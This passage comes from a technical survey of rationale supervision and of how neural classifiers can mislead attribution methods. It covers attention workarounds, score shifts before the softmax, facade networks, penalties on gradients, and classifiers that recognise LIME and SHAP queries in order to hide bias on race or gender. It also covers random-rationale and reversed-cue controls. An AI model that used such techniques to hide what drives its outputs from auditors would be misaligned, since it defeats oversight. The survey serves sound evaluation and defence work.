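The penalty left models able to keep using the words in different ways. To find out how the trained LSTM did so, Pruthi and colleagues set its attention on pronouns to exactly zero. It still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already carried the information to neighbouring positions. The model with only word vectors has no such connections, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. Training had instead lengthened its pronoun vectors, so that even a small attention weight let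 them affect the output. On sequence-to-sequence tasks, different random seeds led to different workarounds.

This penalty is close to rationale supervision if the forbidden words are all the words outside the rationale. For the one-word rationale "hate" in "I hate this movie", 1 − a is then the attention on "hate", and R becomes −λ log α_hate, a standard explanation loss. The main difference is in the data. Pruthi and colleagues forbade words that the models needed for high accuracy, so the label loss rewarded the models for still using them, whereas a sentiment classifier can often ignore "movie" with little loss of accuracy. They also tested no explainer besides attention, so their models might not have misled any other.

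### Adding the same function to every class score

Gradients follow the whole computation, which closes off the LSTM's workaround. They have a weakness of their own, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) derive in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

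pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Add any function g(x) to every score. The probabilities become

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)] = pᵢ.

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the classifier's behaviour is unchanged on every input, including fragments. But the gradient of each score becomes ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any function.

For the example review, let h and m equal 1 when "hate" and "movie" are present and 0 when they are absent. Suppose the scores are

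f_neg = 0.5h + m and f_pos = −0.5h − m.

Adding g = h − m gives

f_neg = 1.5h and f_pos = 0.5h − 2m.

| | Gradient of the negative score (hate, movie) | Probability of "negative" | Without "hate" | Without "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | (0.5, 1) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| After the shift | (1.5, 0) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Before the shift, the gradient gives "movie" twice the importance of "hate". After it, the gradient gives "movie" no importance, although deleting "movie" still lowers the probability three times as much as deleting "hate". An explanation loss on the gradient of the negative score would indicate complete success.

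Some gradients escape the problem. The difference between two class scores does not change, because g cancels in the subtraction. The label loss for class i has the gradient

∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ,

and the shift adds −∇g + (Σⱼ pⱼ)∇g, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Gradients of probabilities escape for the same reason. Deletion tests also escape if they record probabilities, as comprehensiveness does, but not if they record raw scores. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring deletion by probabilities or accuracy.

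*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the shift on VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities did not change. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based explainers and those that add up gradients along a path located the relevant part of an image better from scores than from probabilities. Explaining probabilities is therefore safer when a model may have been shifted, but it may work less well on an ordinary model.

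Using the gradient of the loss doesn't fully protect against manipulation either. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), where m is now the frequency. The ripple changes the loss by at most ε but its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 5,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and its slope by as much as 5. Unlike the shared shift, which leaves the predictions exactly the same, the ripple changes them slightly.

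### A steep component with an almost constant output

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did something similar with text classifiers. They trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to give every class about the same probability while having large gradients at chosen words. They then added its outputs to those of an ordinary BERT classifier. BERT determines the merged model's predictions, but the facade determines most of its gradients. Merging changed accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.7 to 92.8 per cent, and 99 per cent of the predictions stayed the same.

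One facade directed the gradient to the first word of the text. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which each explainer ranked that word highest. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with added noise. For the last column, Wang and colleagues first retrained BERT to have small gradients.

| Explainer | Original | Merged | Merged, with BERT's gradients reduced first |
|---|---|---|---|
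| Gradient | 8.3 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |

The plain merger did little to mislead integrated gradients because the method's word scores must add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on a blank input. A component with an almost constant output therefore adds almost nothing to the total, however large its gradient is at any one point. Reducing BERT's gradients weakened this protection for sentiment, but hardly for natural language inference, where the figure rose from 2.5 to 5.6 per cent.

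The facade could also hide a bias. On biographies of surgeons and physicians, the original model's gradient scores for gendered pronouns were 15 per cent above the average word's. In a merged model they were 56 per cent below it, but integrated gradients still scored the pronouns 54 per cent above average.

Wang and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP to be unaffected, since both use only the model's outputs, but they did not test this. The argument holds if the outputs are nearly the same on the altered texts that those methods query. Wang and colleagues recommend using several explainers that differ as much as possible, and leave open whether one model could mislead them all.

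An auditor who suspects a facade could fine-tune the model to try to remove it, but a different explanation afterwards might reflect either the removal of a facade or other changes that fine-tuning made to the model.

### Penalising one feature's gradient

The broadest result across explainers comes from Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*. They worked with tables of personal data, such as records used to predict income, credit risk or reoffending. Starting from a trained network, they continued training with the loss

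L′ = L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|,

where n is the number of people, xᵢⱼ is person i's value for a sensitive feature j such as gender, and α is 3. The penalty used only the gradient of the label loss, but they checked six explainers. The table shows gender's average rank on income data, where 0 is the most important feature and 13 the least. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network.

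| Explainer | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| Input times gradient | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 |

Gender appeared to have become unimportant under all six explainers, but the explainers are less varied than their number suggests. Dimanov and colleagues estimated SHAP with a method that averages gradients, so only LIME did not use gradients.

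It is less certain that the model still relied on gender. Across four datasets and ten sensitive features, the modified models lost 2 to 6 points of test accuracy on average and gave a different answer from the original for 7 to 19 per cent of people. Part of the fall in the importance scores may therefore reflect a real fall in reliance. Dimanov and colleagues compared the modified models with models trained with the sensitive feature held constant. The modified models were more accurate, which suggests that they still used the feature. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because it does not show how much any prediction would change if someone edited the person's recorded gender.

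They also suggest how a model could keep using a feature with a low gradient, by becoming flat around the values that occur in the data. This is possible because a gradient measures the slope at a single point, while reliance depends on how much the output differs between two points. If gender takes only the values 0 and 1, the output could be flat near both and rise steeply at 0.5, where there are no records. The same could happen with words, because the vectors for "hate" and "like" are separate points and no text contains the points between them. But an explainer that adds up gradients along a path from 0 to 1 would include the steep part. Flattening alone therefore doesn't easily explain the fall in integrated gradients and SHAP, and the models probably lost some of their reliance on the feature.

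Dimanov and colleagues also measured fairness and found that some modified models treated the groups more equally and others less equally. These measures also cannot establish whether a model uses gender, because a model that ignores gender can still treat men and women differently through correlated features such as marital status.

### Recognising an explainer's queries

LIME and SHAP can be misled through the inputs they create. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, began with a classifier f that decided from race or gender alone. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered copies that an explainer makes, then combined f with a harmless classifier ψ:

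e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

People receive the biased decisions, while the explainer mostly measures ψ. This is the same principle as the wrapper that inflates deletion scores.

The method almost always misled LIME. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature used by ψ first for every test record in the data on Florida defendants and on crime in US communities, and for 91 per cent of records in the German credit data. The combined classifier agreed with f on all test records. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.

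SHAP was harder to mislead. When ψ used one irrelevant feature, race or gender was no longer the top-ranked feature for 84 per cent of the Florida records, 85 per cent of the credit records and all of the communities. When ψ used two, the share fell to 67 per cent for the Florida records and 71 per cent for the communities. The combined classifiers also decided some real cases differently from f, agreeing with it for 91 per cent of defendants, 80 per cent of credit applicants and 75 per cent of communities.

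Classifiers built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, and those built to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The two explainers alter inputs differently, so a detector trained on one kind of alteration may miss the other. A developer could presumably train a detector on both, but Slack and colleagues do not report a model that uses one.

An obvious defence is to make the explainer's queries more realistic. *Don't Lie to Me* (2023) lists several earlier attempts to do this through better sampling and proposes its own defence, STEALTH. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the attack, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* attributes the attack's success to queries that lie outside the data.

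*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains classifiers that take a vote among predictions from random groups of features. It mathematically guarantees that if an attacker alters the label by changing a limited number of an input's features, a certain number of the changed features will appear among the explainer's highest-ranked ones. The proof relies on the fact that the attacker can change only the votes of groups containing an altered feature, so the guarantee doesn't cover a developer who trains the classifier to mislead. Such classifiers may still be harder to disguise with Slack and colleagues' method, because they process fragments of the input for every prediction, not only when someone asks for an explanation.

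### Which of these routes ordinary training could find

Rationale supervision is not intended to deceive, so it produces a misleading model only if gradient descent reaches one while lowering the two losses. This is much more likely by some routes than by others.

A model can learn to produce misleading attention without anyone designing it to. Pruthi and colleagues trained models with a penalty much like an explanation loss, and ordinary gradient descent found the workarounds. Similarly, Ferreira and colleagues found that a model trained with supervision on its top-layer attention can still process other words in its lower layers. The same workaround can mislead attention rollout, which ignores vector lengths.

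Training could also easily produce the shared shift. In a typical classifier, the last layer computes each score as fᵢ = wᵢ·z, where z is the network's summary of the text and wᵢ is a weight vector for class i. Adding the same vector u to every wᵢ adds u·z(x) to every score, which is a shift of the kind derived above. The label loss does not change with u, but an explanation loss on score gradients can fall, and gradient descent will then move in that direction.

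However, the same vector u has to work for all texts, so it may correct the gradients only partly unless the lower layers also change. The results for input times gradient suggest that the shift did not solve the problem. If it had, Ferreira and colleagues should have been able to match the rationales easily and without losing accuracy, but they could not. This inference holds only if they explained raw scores, because the shift cannot affect gradients of probabilities.

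A facade is less likely to arise by accident, since Wang and colleagues trained theirs separately with a loss designed for the purpose. When they tried to manipulate the gradients of a whole text model directly, its accuracy dropped noticeably. Flattened gradients are more plausible, because some explanation losses penalise gradients on unmarked words much as Dimanov and colleagues penalised the gradient on gender. But Dimanov and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks on tabular data, and their models' predictions changed too.

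Ordinary rationale supervision is unlikely to teach a model to recognise LIME or SHAP queries unless it also trains the model on masked inputs.

Agreement among explainers is therefore stronger evidence of a change in the model after some kinds of supervision than after others. If a developer supervised attention and both integrated gradients and LIME moved towards the rationale, nothing in these studies suggests that this could happen by accident without some change in the model. If the developer supervised input times gradient, agreement from other gradient methods adds much less evidence, because a penalty on one gradient can move them all. In that case, the developer can compute the gradients of both the scores and the probabilities before and after supervision, which takes little compute. A match with the rationale that improves only for the scores would point to a shift shared by all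 the class scores.

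## Random rationales and planted cues as controls

Training can make several explainers give misleading results at once, so an experimenter may prefer to change the data instead of using explainers. One control replaces the human rationales with random ones. For "I hate this movie", the explanation loss might reward attention to "this" instead of "hate". If accuracy rises as much as it does with human rationales, the improvement did not come from anything the annotators knew. Another control plants a cue in the training texts and reverses its link to the label in the test texts. The experimenter knows which label the cue suggests and which is correct, so wrong answers show how often the model followed the cue.

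### Irrelevant regions in visual question answering

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested HINT and SCR, two methods for training visual question answering networks. Both use an explanation loss on gradients. HINT penalises a network when its ranking of image regions differs from a human ranking. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does.

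The test questions came from VQA-CP v2, a dataset in which the common answers to similar questions differ between training and testing. For example, the more common answer to yes-or-no questions is "no" in training and "yes" in testing. A network that relies only on the wording of the question will therefore do badly on the test.

Shrestha and colleagues trained each method with the human importance scores, with the opposite of those scores, and with random scores. They drew the random scores either once or again for every pass through the data. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over five runs.

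| Importance scores used in training | HINT, training questions | HINT, test questions | SCR, training questions | SCR, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Opposite of human | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, drawn once | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

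Both methods improved test accuracy by eight or nine points, whichever image regions they favoured. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss regularises the network by making it forget which answers were common in training. To check this, they replaced it with a loss that needs no image regions and trains the network to score every possible answer zero. Applying this loss to 1 per cent of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9 per cent.

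The results by question type support their explanation. With human scores, HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent, but only from 12.0 to 13.8 on questions about numbers and from 47.2 to 47.5 on other questions. Weakening a habit of answering "no" would help mainly with yes-or-no questions, whereas better use of the image should also have helped with counting.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a network using the right regions should improve on both training and test questions, whereas these networks got worse on the training questions. This is much weaker evidence than the random scores, because a network that stops using a cue loses accuracy on questions where the cue works.

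Although overall accuracy was equal, the human scores may have helped a little on questions where guessing was harder. On questions outside the yes-or-no and number categories, SCR's accuracy was 48.0 per cent with human scores and 45.1 per cent with random ones. The random scores made up the difference on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy was 74.7 per cent with random scores and 70.3 per cent with human ones.

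The human scores also changed the networks' explanations very little. Under HINT, the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones rose from 0.01 to 0.10. The experiment shows that the accuracy gain did not depend on human information, but it cannot show what would happen if a network adopted the human ranking.

### When the human annotations are poor

Human annotations may do no better than random ones because the human annotations are bad. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found bad annotations in GQA, another collection of questions about images. The program that detects objects in each image often misses or misnames some, and only 30 per cent of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. Researchers also usually match human annotations to detected objects by location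 alone. In GQA, this marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 had the right content.

Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training images and tested networks on questions with a shifted mix of answers. They kept only questions whose images contained everything needed to answer them. One of their methods, which aligns the network's attention with the human annotations, lowered accuracy from 55.9 to 55.3 per cent with the original training data. With the corrected images, it raised accuracy from 62.5 to 64.0 per cent when they matched objects by location, and to 66.2 per cent when they also checked the content.

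The last two figures come from the same images and the same loss, so the 2.2-point gain from better annotations is hard to attribute to general regularisation. For HINT and SCR, however, the same improvement in the annotations added less than one point. The method of Ying and colleagues also scored 3.5 points lower than ordinary training on shifted questions when the annotations were random.

### Random tokens in text classification

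Herrewijnen and colleagues applied the random control to text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, on full film reviews, film-review snippets, hateful and offensive posts, and comments for or against a topic. Training sets ranged from 100 texts to the whole collection, and each result is an average over three seeds.

They supervised the last layer's attention, averaged over its heads, with five losses. Three measure how far the attention weights are from the target: squared error, absolute error and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two as probability distributions. Order loss trains the model to give every rationale token more attention than any unmarked token, and attention mass penalises the total weight on unmarked tokens.

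The control used as many random tokens in each text as the annotators had marked. The table gives F1 for BERT trained on film reviews with Kullback–Leibler divergence and tested first on reviews from the same collection, then on Yelp business reviews.

| Training reviews | Film reviews: none | Human | Random | Yelp: none | Human | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
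| 500 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 500 reviews, supervision with human rationales added 27 points on Yelp, and supervision with random tokens added 25. Without the random control, researchers would have credited the human rationales with a gain that random tokens nearly matched. With all 1,472 reviews, there was almost no room for improvement.

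Herrewijnen and colleagues chose the control tokens at random but avoided those people had marked wherever they could. In the snippets, people had marked about 10 of 22 tokens, so the control used most of the remaining 12 and trained attention away from the words people had chosen. It is therefore more striking when the control does as well as human rationales. Cases where human rationales do better are harder to interpret, because the control may have done some harm.

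Human rationales did much better than random tokens in one case, when DeBERTa had only 500 posts from the hate speech collection. It scored 0.39 without rationale supervision. Four of the five losses raised this to between 0.69 and 0.71 with human rationales, but only to between 0.45 and 0.64 with random tokens. Since the random tokens did not lower the score, harm from them cannot explain the whole difference. The annotators' knowledge probably helped when there were few posts to learn from. With all 14,102 posts, DeBERTa scored between 0.71 and 0.74 with either kind of supervision.

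The stance results are weak evidence because the test set contained only 21 comments, so misclassifying one more comment lowers accuracy by almost five percentage points.

### Training on shuffled labels

Herrewijnen and colleagues trained models on texts with shuffled labels to find out why random tokens help. The words in these texts don't predict the labels, so a model can reduce its training loss only by memorising the examples. Unsupervised BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Models with attention supervision did not, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the supervision used human rationales or random tokens.

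Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the extra loss adds noise to training and so slows overfitting. This fits the larger gains on small training sets, which are easier to memorise. It also fits the finding that a loss that spreads attention evenly over all tokens performed about as well as no supervision. Slower memorisation could plausibly explain gains on real labels too, but the experiment does not rule out an additional benefit from human rationales, since they cannot identify useful evidence for shuffled labels.

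### What SHAP showed

Herrewijnen and colleagues next applied SHAP to 100 test texts per dataset (21 for stance) and used AUC (0 to 1) to measure how well its scores matched the human rationales. When they supervised DeBERTa on all the film-review snippets with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the AUC for attention rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while the AUC for SHAP went from 0.57 to 0.56. Ferreira and colleagues had already found little change in most of their unsupervised explainers.

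They also report that the two matches do not correlate across models, but for BERT on film reviews, their figure shows a correlation of 0.7 with human rationales. That correlation probably arises because both matches improve with more training data, so it is weak evidence that attention supervision changed the SHAP scores.

The hate speech results show why explainer tests need a random control too. After training on all the posts, SHAP's match for DeBERTa was 0.57 without supervision, 0.68 to 0.75 with human rationales, and 0.65 to 0.74 with random tokens, which were mostly words that people had left unmarked. Most of the rise therefore came from something about the extra loss other than the human information. Without the random control, the rise with human rationales would have looked like good evidence that the model had come to rely on the marked words.

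### Planted punctuation

In ordinary reviews, nobody knows exactly which words a model should stop using, so Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a cue in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of 500 training reviews. They replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks with question marks in negative ones, so "I hate this movie." became "I hate this movie?".

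They tested each model on reviews with the same cue as in training, on reviews with the cue reversed ("I hate this movie!") and on unmodified reviews. A model that relies on the punctuation should score almost perfectly with the same cue and fail with the reversed one. The table gives F1 for models trained with the cue in 75 per cent of reviews.

| Model | Supervision | Same cue | Reversed cue | Unmodified |
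|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT, squared error | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT, squared error | Human rationales | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa | None | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | Human rationales | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

Training with human rationales made BERT much better at classifying unmodified reviews, so it must have learned more from the reviews' words. Yet when the planted punctuation was present, BERT still followed it almost every time. The supervision taught BERT to use other evidence when the cue was absent, but not to ignore the cue.

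DeBERTa became less dependent on the cue, but an F1 of 0.37 is still low. The test set has nearly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so random guessing would score about 0.5 and giving every review the same label would score about 0.33. DeBERTa scored high on the other two test sets, so it had not stopped classifying. When the punctuation and the words conflicted, it still followed the punctuation more often.

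The random tokens never included exclamation or question marks, so the control also trained attention away from the cue. This may be why it raised DeBERTa's score on reversed cues from 0.05 to 0.20. If human rationales really did better than the random ones, directing attention to opinion words must have helped beyond any effect of avoiding the punctuation.

These are the most favourable comparisons, and results with the other losses are mixed. For BERT on unmodified reviews, human rationales beat random tokens by 0.05 to 0.35 with four of the five losses, and the two tied with order loss. For DeBERTa on reversed cues, attention mass and Kullback–Leibler divergence each gave the same low score with human rationales as with random tokens. Order loss gave 0.45 with human rationales and 0.31 with random tokens, but its scores on unmodified reviews fell to about 0.7, so part of its apparent success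 came from classifying badly.

A stronger explanation loss may help more. In a further experiment with the cue in half the reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues increased λ, the weight on this loss, and performance on reversed cues clearly improved with human rationales. They had normally chosen λ to maximise F1 on validation texts. For BERT with squared error and 500 ordinary reviews, this selected 0.34 from a range of 0.1 to 100. Choosing λ this way can favour a weight too small to stop the model from relying on a cue.

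### Why behaviour changed and SHAP did not

For the DeBERTa models in the table, SHAP's match with the human rationales was 0.56 without supervision, 0.55 with random tokens and 0.57 with human rationales. These scores did not reflect the change in the models' predictions on reversed cues.

The change in behaviour may have been partly chance. The 0.37 had a standard deviation of 0.24 across three seeds, larger than the 0.17 difference from random tokens, so a single unusual seed could have produced much of the advantage. Even the 0.24 is uncertain, because Herrewijnen and colleagues report the same standard deviations for human rationales whether the cue was in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of reviews, which looks like a copying error. Their standard deviations for unmodified reviews also repeat those for reviews with the same cue, so there is no reliable estimate of the spread behind BERT's rise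 from 0.55 to 0.83.

Three seeds are better than the one that *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) used to retrain two rationale-based hate speech classifiers. But with only 500 training reviews, which texts a model sees first can matter a lot. The advantage of human rationales for BERT is more convincing than the one for DeBERTa because it appeared with several losses.

A more likely reason for the lack of change in SHAP is that its match with the rationales could hardly have detected one. The film reviews contain 489 tokens on average, of which people marked 33, leaving 456 unmarked. Suppose 25 of those are planted punctuation marks. AUC compares every marked token with every unmarked one, so the planted marks take part in

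25 / 456 ≈ 0.055

of the comparisons. If they went from outranking every rationale token to ranking below all of them, AUC would rise by only 0.055. DeBERTa gave up the cue only partly, so the expected rise is smaller still, and SHAP's match already varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between seeds.

SHAP may therefore have registered the change correctly even though it did not show in the summary score. The published scores are not enough to tell, but Herrewijnen and colleagues could have checked by recording where SHAP ranked the planted marks, as Bastings and colleagues did with their invented tokens. If the marks had kept their high ranks in a model that relied on them less, the error would have been in SHAP.

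SHAP could also have been insensitive to the cue, because Herrewijnen and colleagues used a version that removes nested groups of neighbouring tokens to save computation. In a long review, a punctuation mark may share its score with the surrounding words, making the cue harder to distinguish from the text.

### Reversed cues in chest X-rays

A similar mismatch appeared in an experiment with ten seeds. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or the back. In training, 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from one view, a relationship that was reversed in testing. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

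One method trained the network to respond to a whole image as it would if the pixels outside the experts' boxes were shuffled. The table gives test AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between the boxes and the areas that two explainers rated most important. Occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered. GradMask, an explanation loss, penalises gradients outside the boxes.

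| Training | Test AUC, view reversed | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Matching the shuffled copy | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The network trained to match the shuffled copies had largely stopped following the view, but its explanations overlapped less with the experts' boxes than before. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 0.05, the rise in AUC is very unlikely to be due to chance. The occlusion result is also notable because occlusion measures actual changes in the output.

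The explanations did improve along with accuracy on artificial images, where the planted cue was a box in a corner, well away from the shapes that determined the label. The direction from which an X-ray is taken affects the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can stop using that cue without its explanation clearly shifting from one place to another. Viviano and colleagues note that misleading features may also remain inside the experts' boxes. The location of the cue explains the film review results less well, because punctuation has a definite place in a text. The arithmetic of the summary score is a better explanation there.

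### How training could pass these controls

In the punctuation experiment, the human rationales left out most of the planted cue by design. People highlight phrases such as "a lame-brained big-screen version" but seldom the punctuation that ends a sentence, so the explanation loss directly discouraged attention to the cue. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) went further and penalised the importance of cues they had planted. They added "text" to positive film-review sentences and "video" to negative ones. The penalty raised accuracy on sentences without this bias from 56.6 to 75.4 per cent.

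Such a result shows that training can stop a model from relying on a cue outside the rationale, but not what happens when a misleading cue lies inside it. An experimenter could test this by inserting an invented word into the marked phrases that predicts one label in training and the opposite label in testing. Successful rationale supervision might then make the model rely on the cue more. Planting one cue inside the rationale and another outside it would show whether the model had learned to use the relevant words or just whichever words people had marked.

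A model can also score higher on reversed cues while getting worse at the task overall. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own colour in training and inverted the colours in testing. An ordinary network got 0.2 per cent right. A penalty based on expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, raised this to 10 per cent, but only by making the network give the same answer every time. Rieger and colleagues' own method reached 31 per cent, compared with the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing.

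Developers who know that a test reverses a cue can exploit this. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that most methods evaluated on VQA-CP relied on how its test set was built, and that almost all had used that test set to choose between models. One of the paper's baselines picks answers at random, favouring those rare in training. On some question types, such simple baselines beat the best published results. Testing on the original cue as well would catch this strategy, because a model that does the opposite of what the cue suggests will fail there. Unmodified texts are a further check, and developers should choose λ without looking at the reversed test set.

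The random control is also flawed because human rationales follow patterns that a network can learn, such as the use of words like "hate" and "breathtaking", while randomly chosen tokens follow none. A network may therefore benefit more from human rationales because learning to find opinion words improves its general grasp of the text, even while its decisions still rest partly on the original cue. BERT's results with the planted punctuation are consistent with this. A control with a learnable but irrelevant pattern, such as marking every name in a review, would be a fairer comparison. The experimenter would also need to tune λ separately for each kind of rationale, since a value chosen for human rationales could disadvantage the control.

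## Counterfactual token edits

The planted-punctuation experiment changed one mark at the end of a sentence to measure how much a model relied on it. Counterfactual token edits do the same with naturally occurring words. An experimenter replaces one word in a real review, keeps everything else and compares the model's outputs for the two versions. If the replacement is well chosen, a person could have written either version, which is seldom true when a word is deleted.

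### Sensitivity and invariance error

One kind of edit replaces a rationale word with a neutral one, so that "I hate this movie" becomes "I watched this movie". The other kind replaces a word outside the rationale with one that leaves the correct label unchanged, as in "I hate this film". Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label of the original text. Averaging over many texts,

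sensitivity = average of p(x) − p(x with a rationale word replaced)

invariance error = average of |p(x) − p(x with an unmarked word replaced)|

A model that relies on the rationale should have high sensitivity and low invariance error. Swapping "movie" for "film" may lower the probability of "negative" while the opposite swap raises it, and without the absolute value the two changes would cancel.

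The choice of edits affects both numbers. Replacing "this" with "that" would change almost any classifier's output very little, so a test full of such edits would find every model invariant. The experimenter also has to check that edits outside the rationale really do preserve the label, since annotators can leave a word such as "never" unmarked. (Contrast sets, in which people edit texts so that the correct label changes, ask more of a model.)

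### The same edits on three models

To isolate the effect of human rationales, the experimenter tests the same edits on a model trained without rationales, a model trained with random rationales, and a model trained with human rationales. The numbers below are invented and show the probability each model assigns to "negative".

| Model | "I hate this movie" | "I watched this movie" | "I hate this film" | Sensitivity | Invariance error |
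|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Random rationales | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Human rationales | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

Supervision with human rationales lowered the invariance error by 0.20 compared with the unsupervised model. Random rationales lowered it by 0.07, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on information about which words matter. Sensitivity rose only with human rationales. If supervision had changed only the displayed explanation, the bottom row would look like one of the rows above it, even if the model clearly highlighted "hate".

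In a real comparison, over many texts and several training runs, the experimenter should fix the edits before looking at any outputs.

### Training the scores of identity words to zero

The best-known edits of this kind change words for groups of people. Toxicity classifiers often learn that these words predict abuse, because many of the training comments that contain them are abusive. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, tried to remove this association from a convolutional network trained on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. Their explanation loss is the squared distance between a word's integrated gradients score and a target, which they set to 0 for a list of identity words. They left other words unconstrained. This is the reverse of the usual rationale supervision, since the list contains words that should not count as reasons.

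The ordinary network gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" a score of 0.085. With the extra loss added during training, the scores were 0.141 and 0.144.

Liu and Avci then put identity words into a larger set of templates, some harmless ("Being [identity] is wonderful") and some toxic ("You are a moronic [identity]"). They took the difference between each identity word's false-positive rate and the overall rate, and added up these differences across identity words, so the total can exceed 1. They did the same for false negatives. AUC in the table measures how well the network ranks toxic templates above harmless ones.

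| Training | Average score of "gay" | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | AUC, templates | F1, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.272 | 2.77 | 3.51 | 0.885 | 0.728 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity words | 0.353 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 0.850 | 0.739 |
| One symbol in place of every identity word | −0.006 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.930 | 0.607 |
| Identity scores trained to zero | 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.952 | 0.752 |

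The model's behaviour changed along with the scores here. The gaps, which depend only on predictions, almost vanished. A network that called every template harmless would also have no gaps, but it could not have raised AUC to 0.952. General regularisation is unlikely to have caused so large a change, although Liu and Avci did not train a control that penalised randomly chosen words.

They acknowledge that their network also ignores identity words used as insults. The templates cannot detect this problem because their toxicity comes from words such as "moronic". In a rough check on real comments with identity words, the network missed toxic comments in 5.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.7 per cent for the ordinary network.

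In another experiment, closer to rationale supervision, Liu and Avci set a target of 1 for known toxic words and trained on a fraction of the data. With 5 per cent of the data, the average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462, and accuracy clearly improved. They did not replace the toxic words in test comments, so the result does not show how much the model's sensitivity to those words rose.

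Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on posts from Gab and penalised the importance of 25 group words, such as "muslim" and "black". To measure a word's importance, their explainer masks the word and records the change in the difference between the "hate" and "non-hate" scores. It averages this change over many versions of the neighbouring words supplied by a language model. Because the explainer uses the difference, the model cannot reduce the penalty by adding the same function to both scores.

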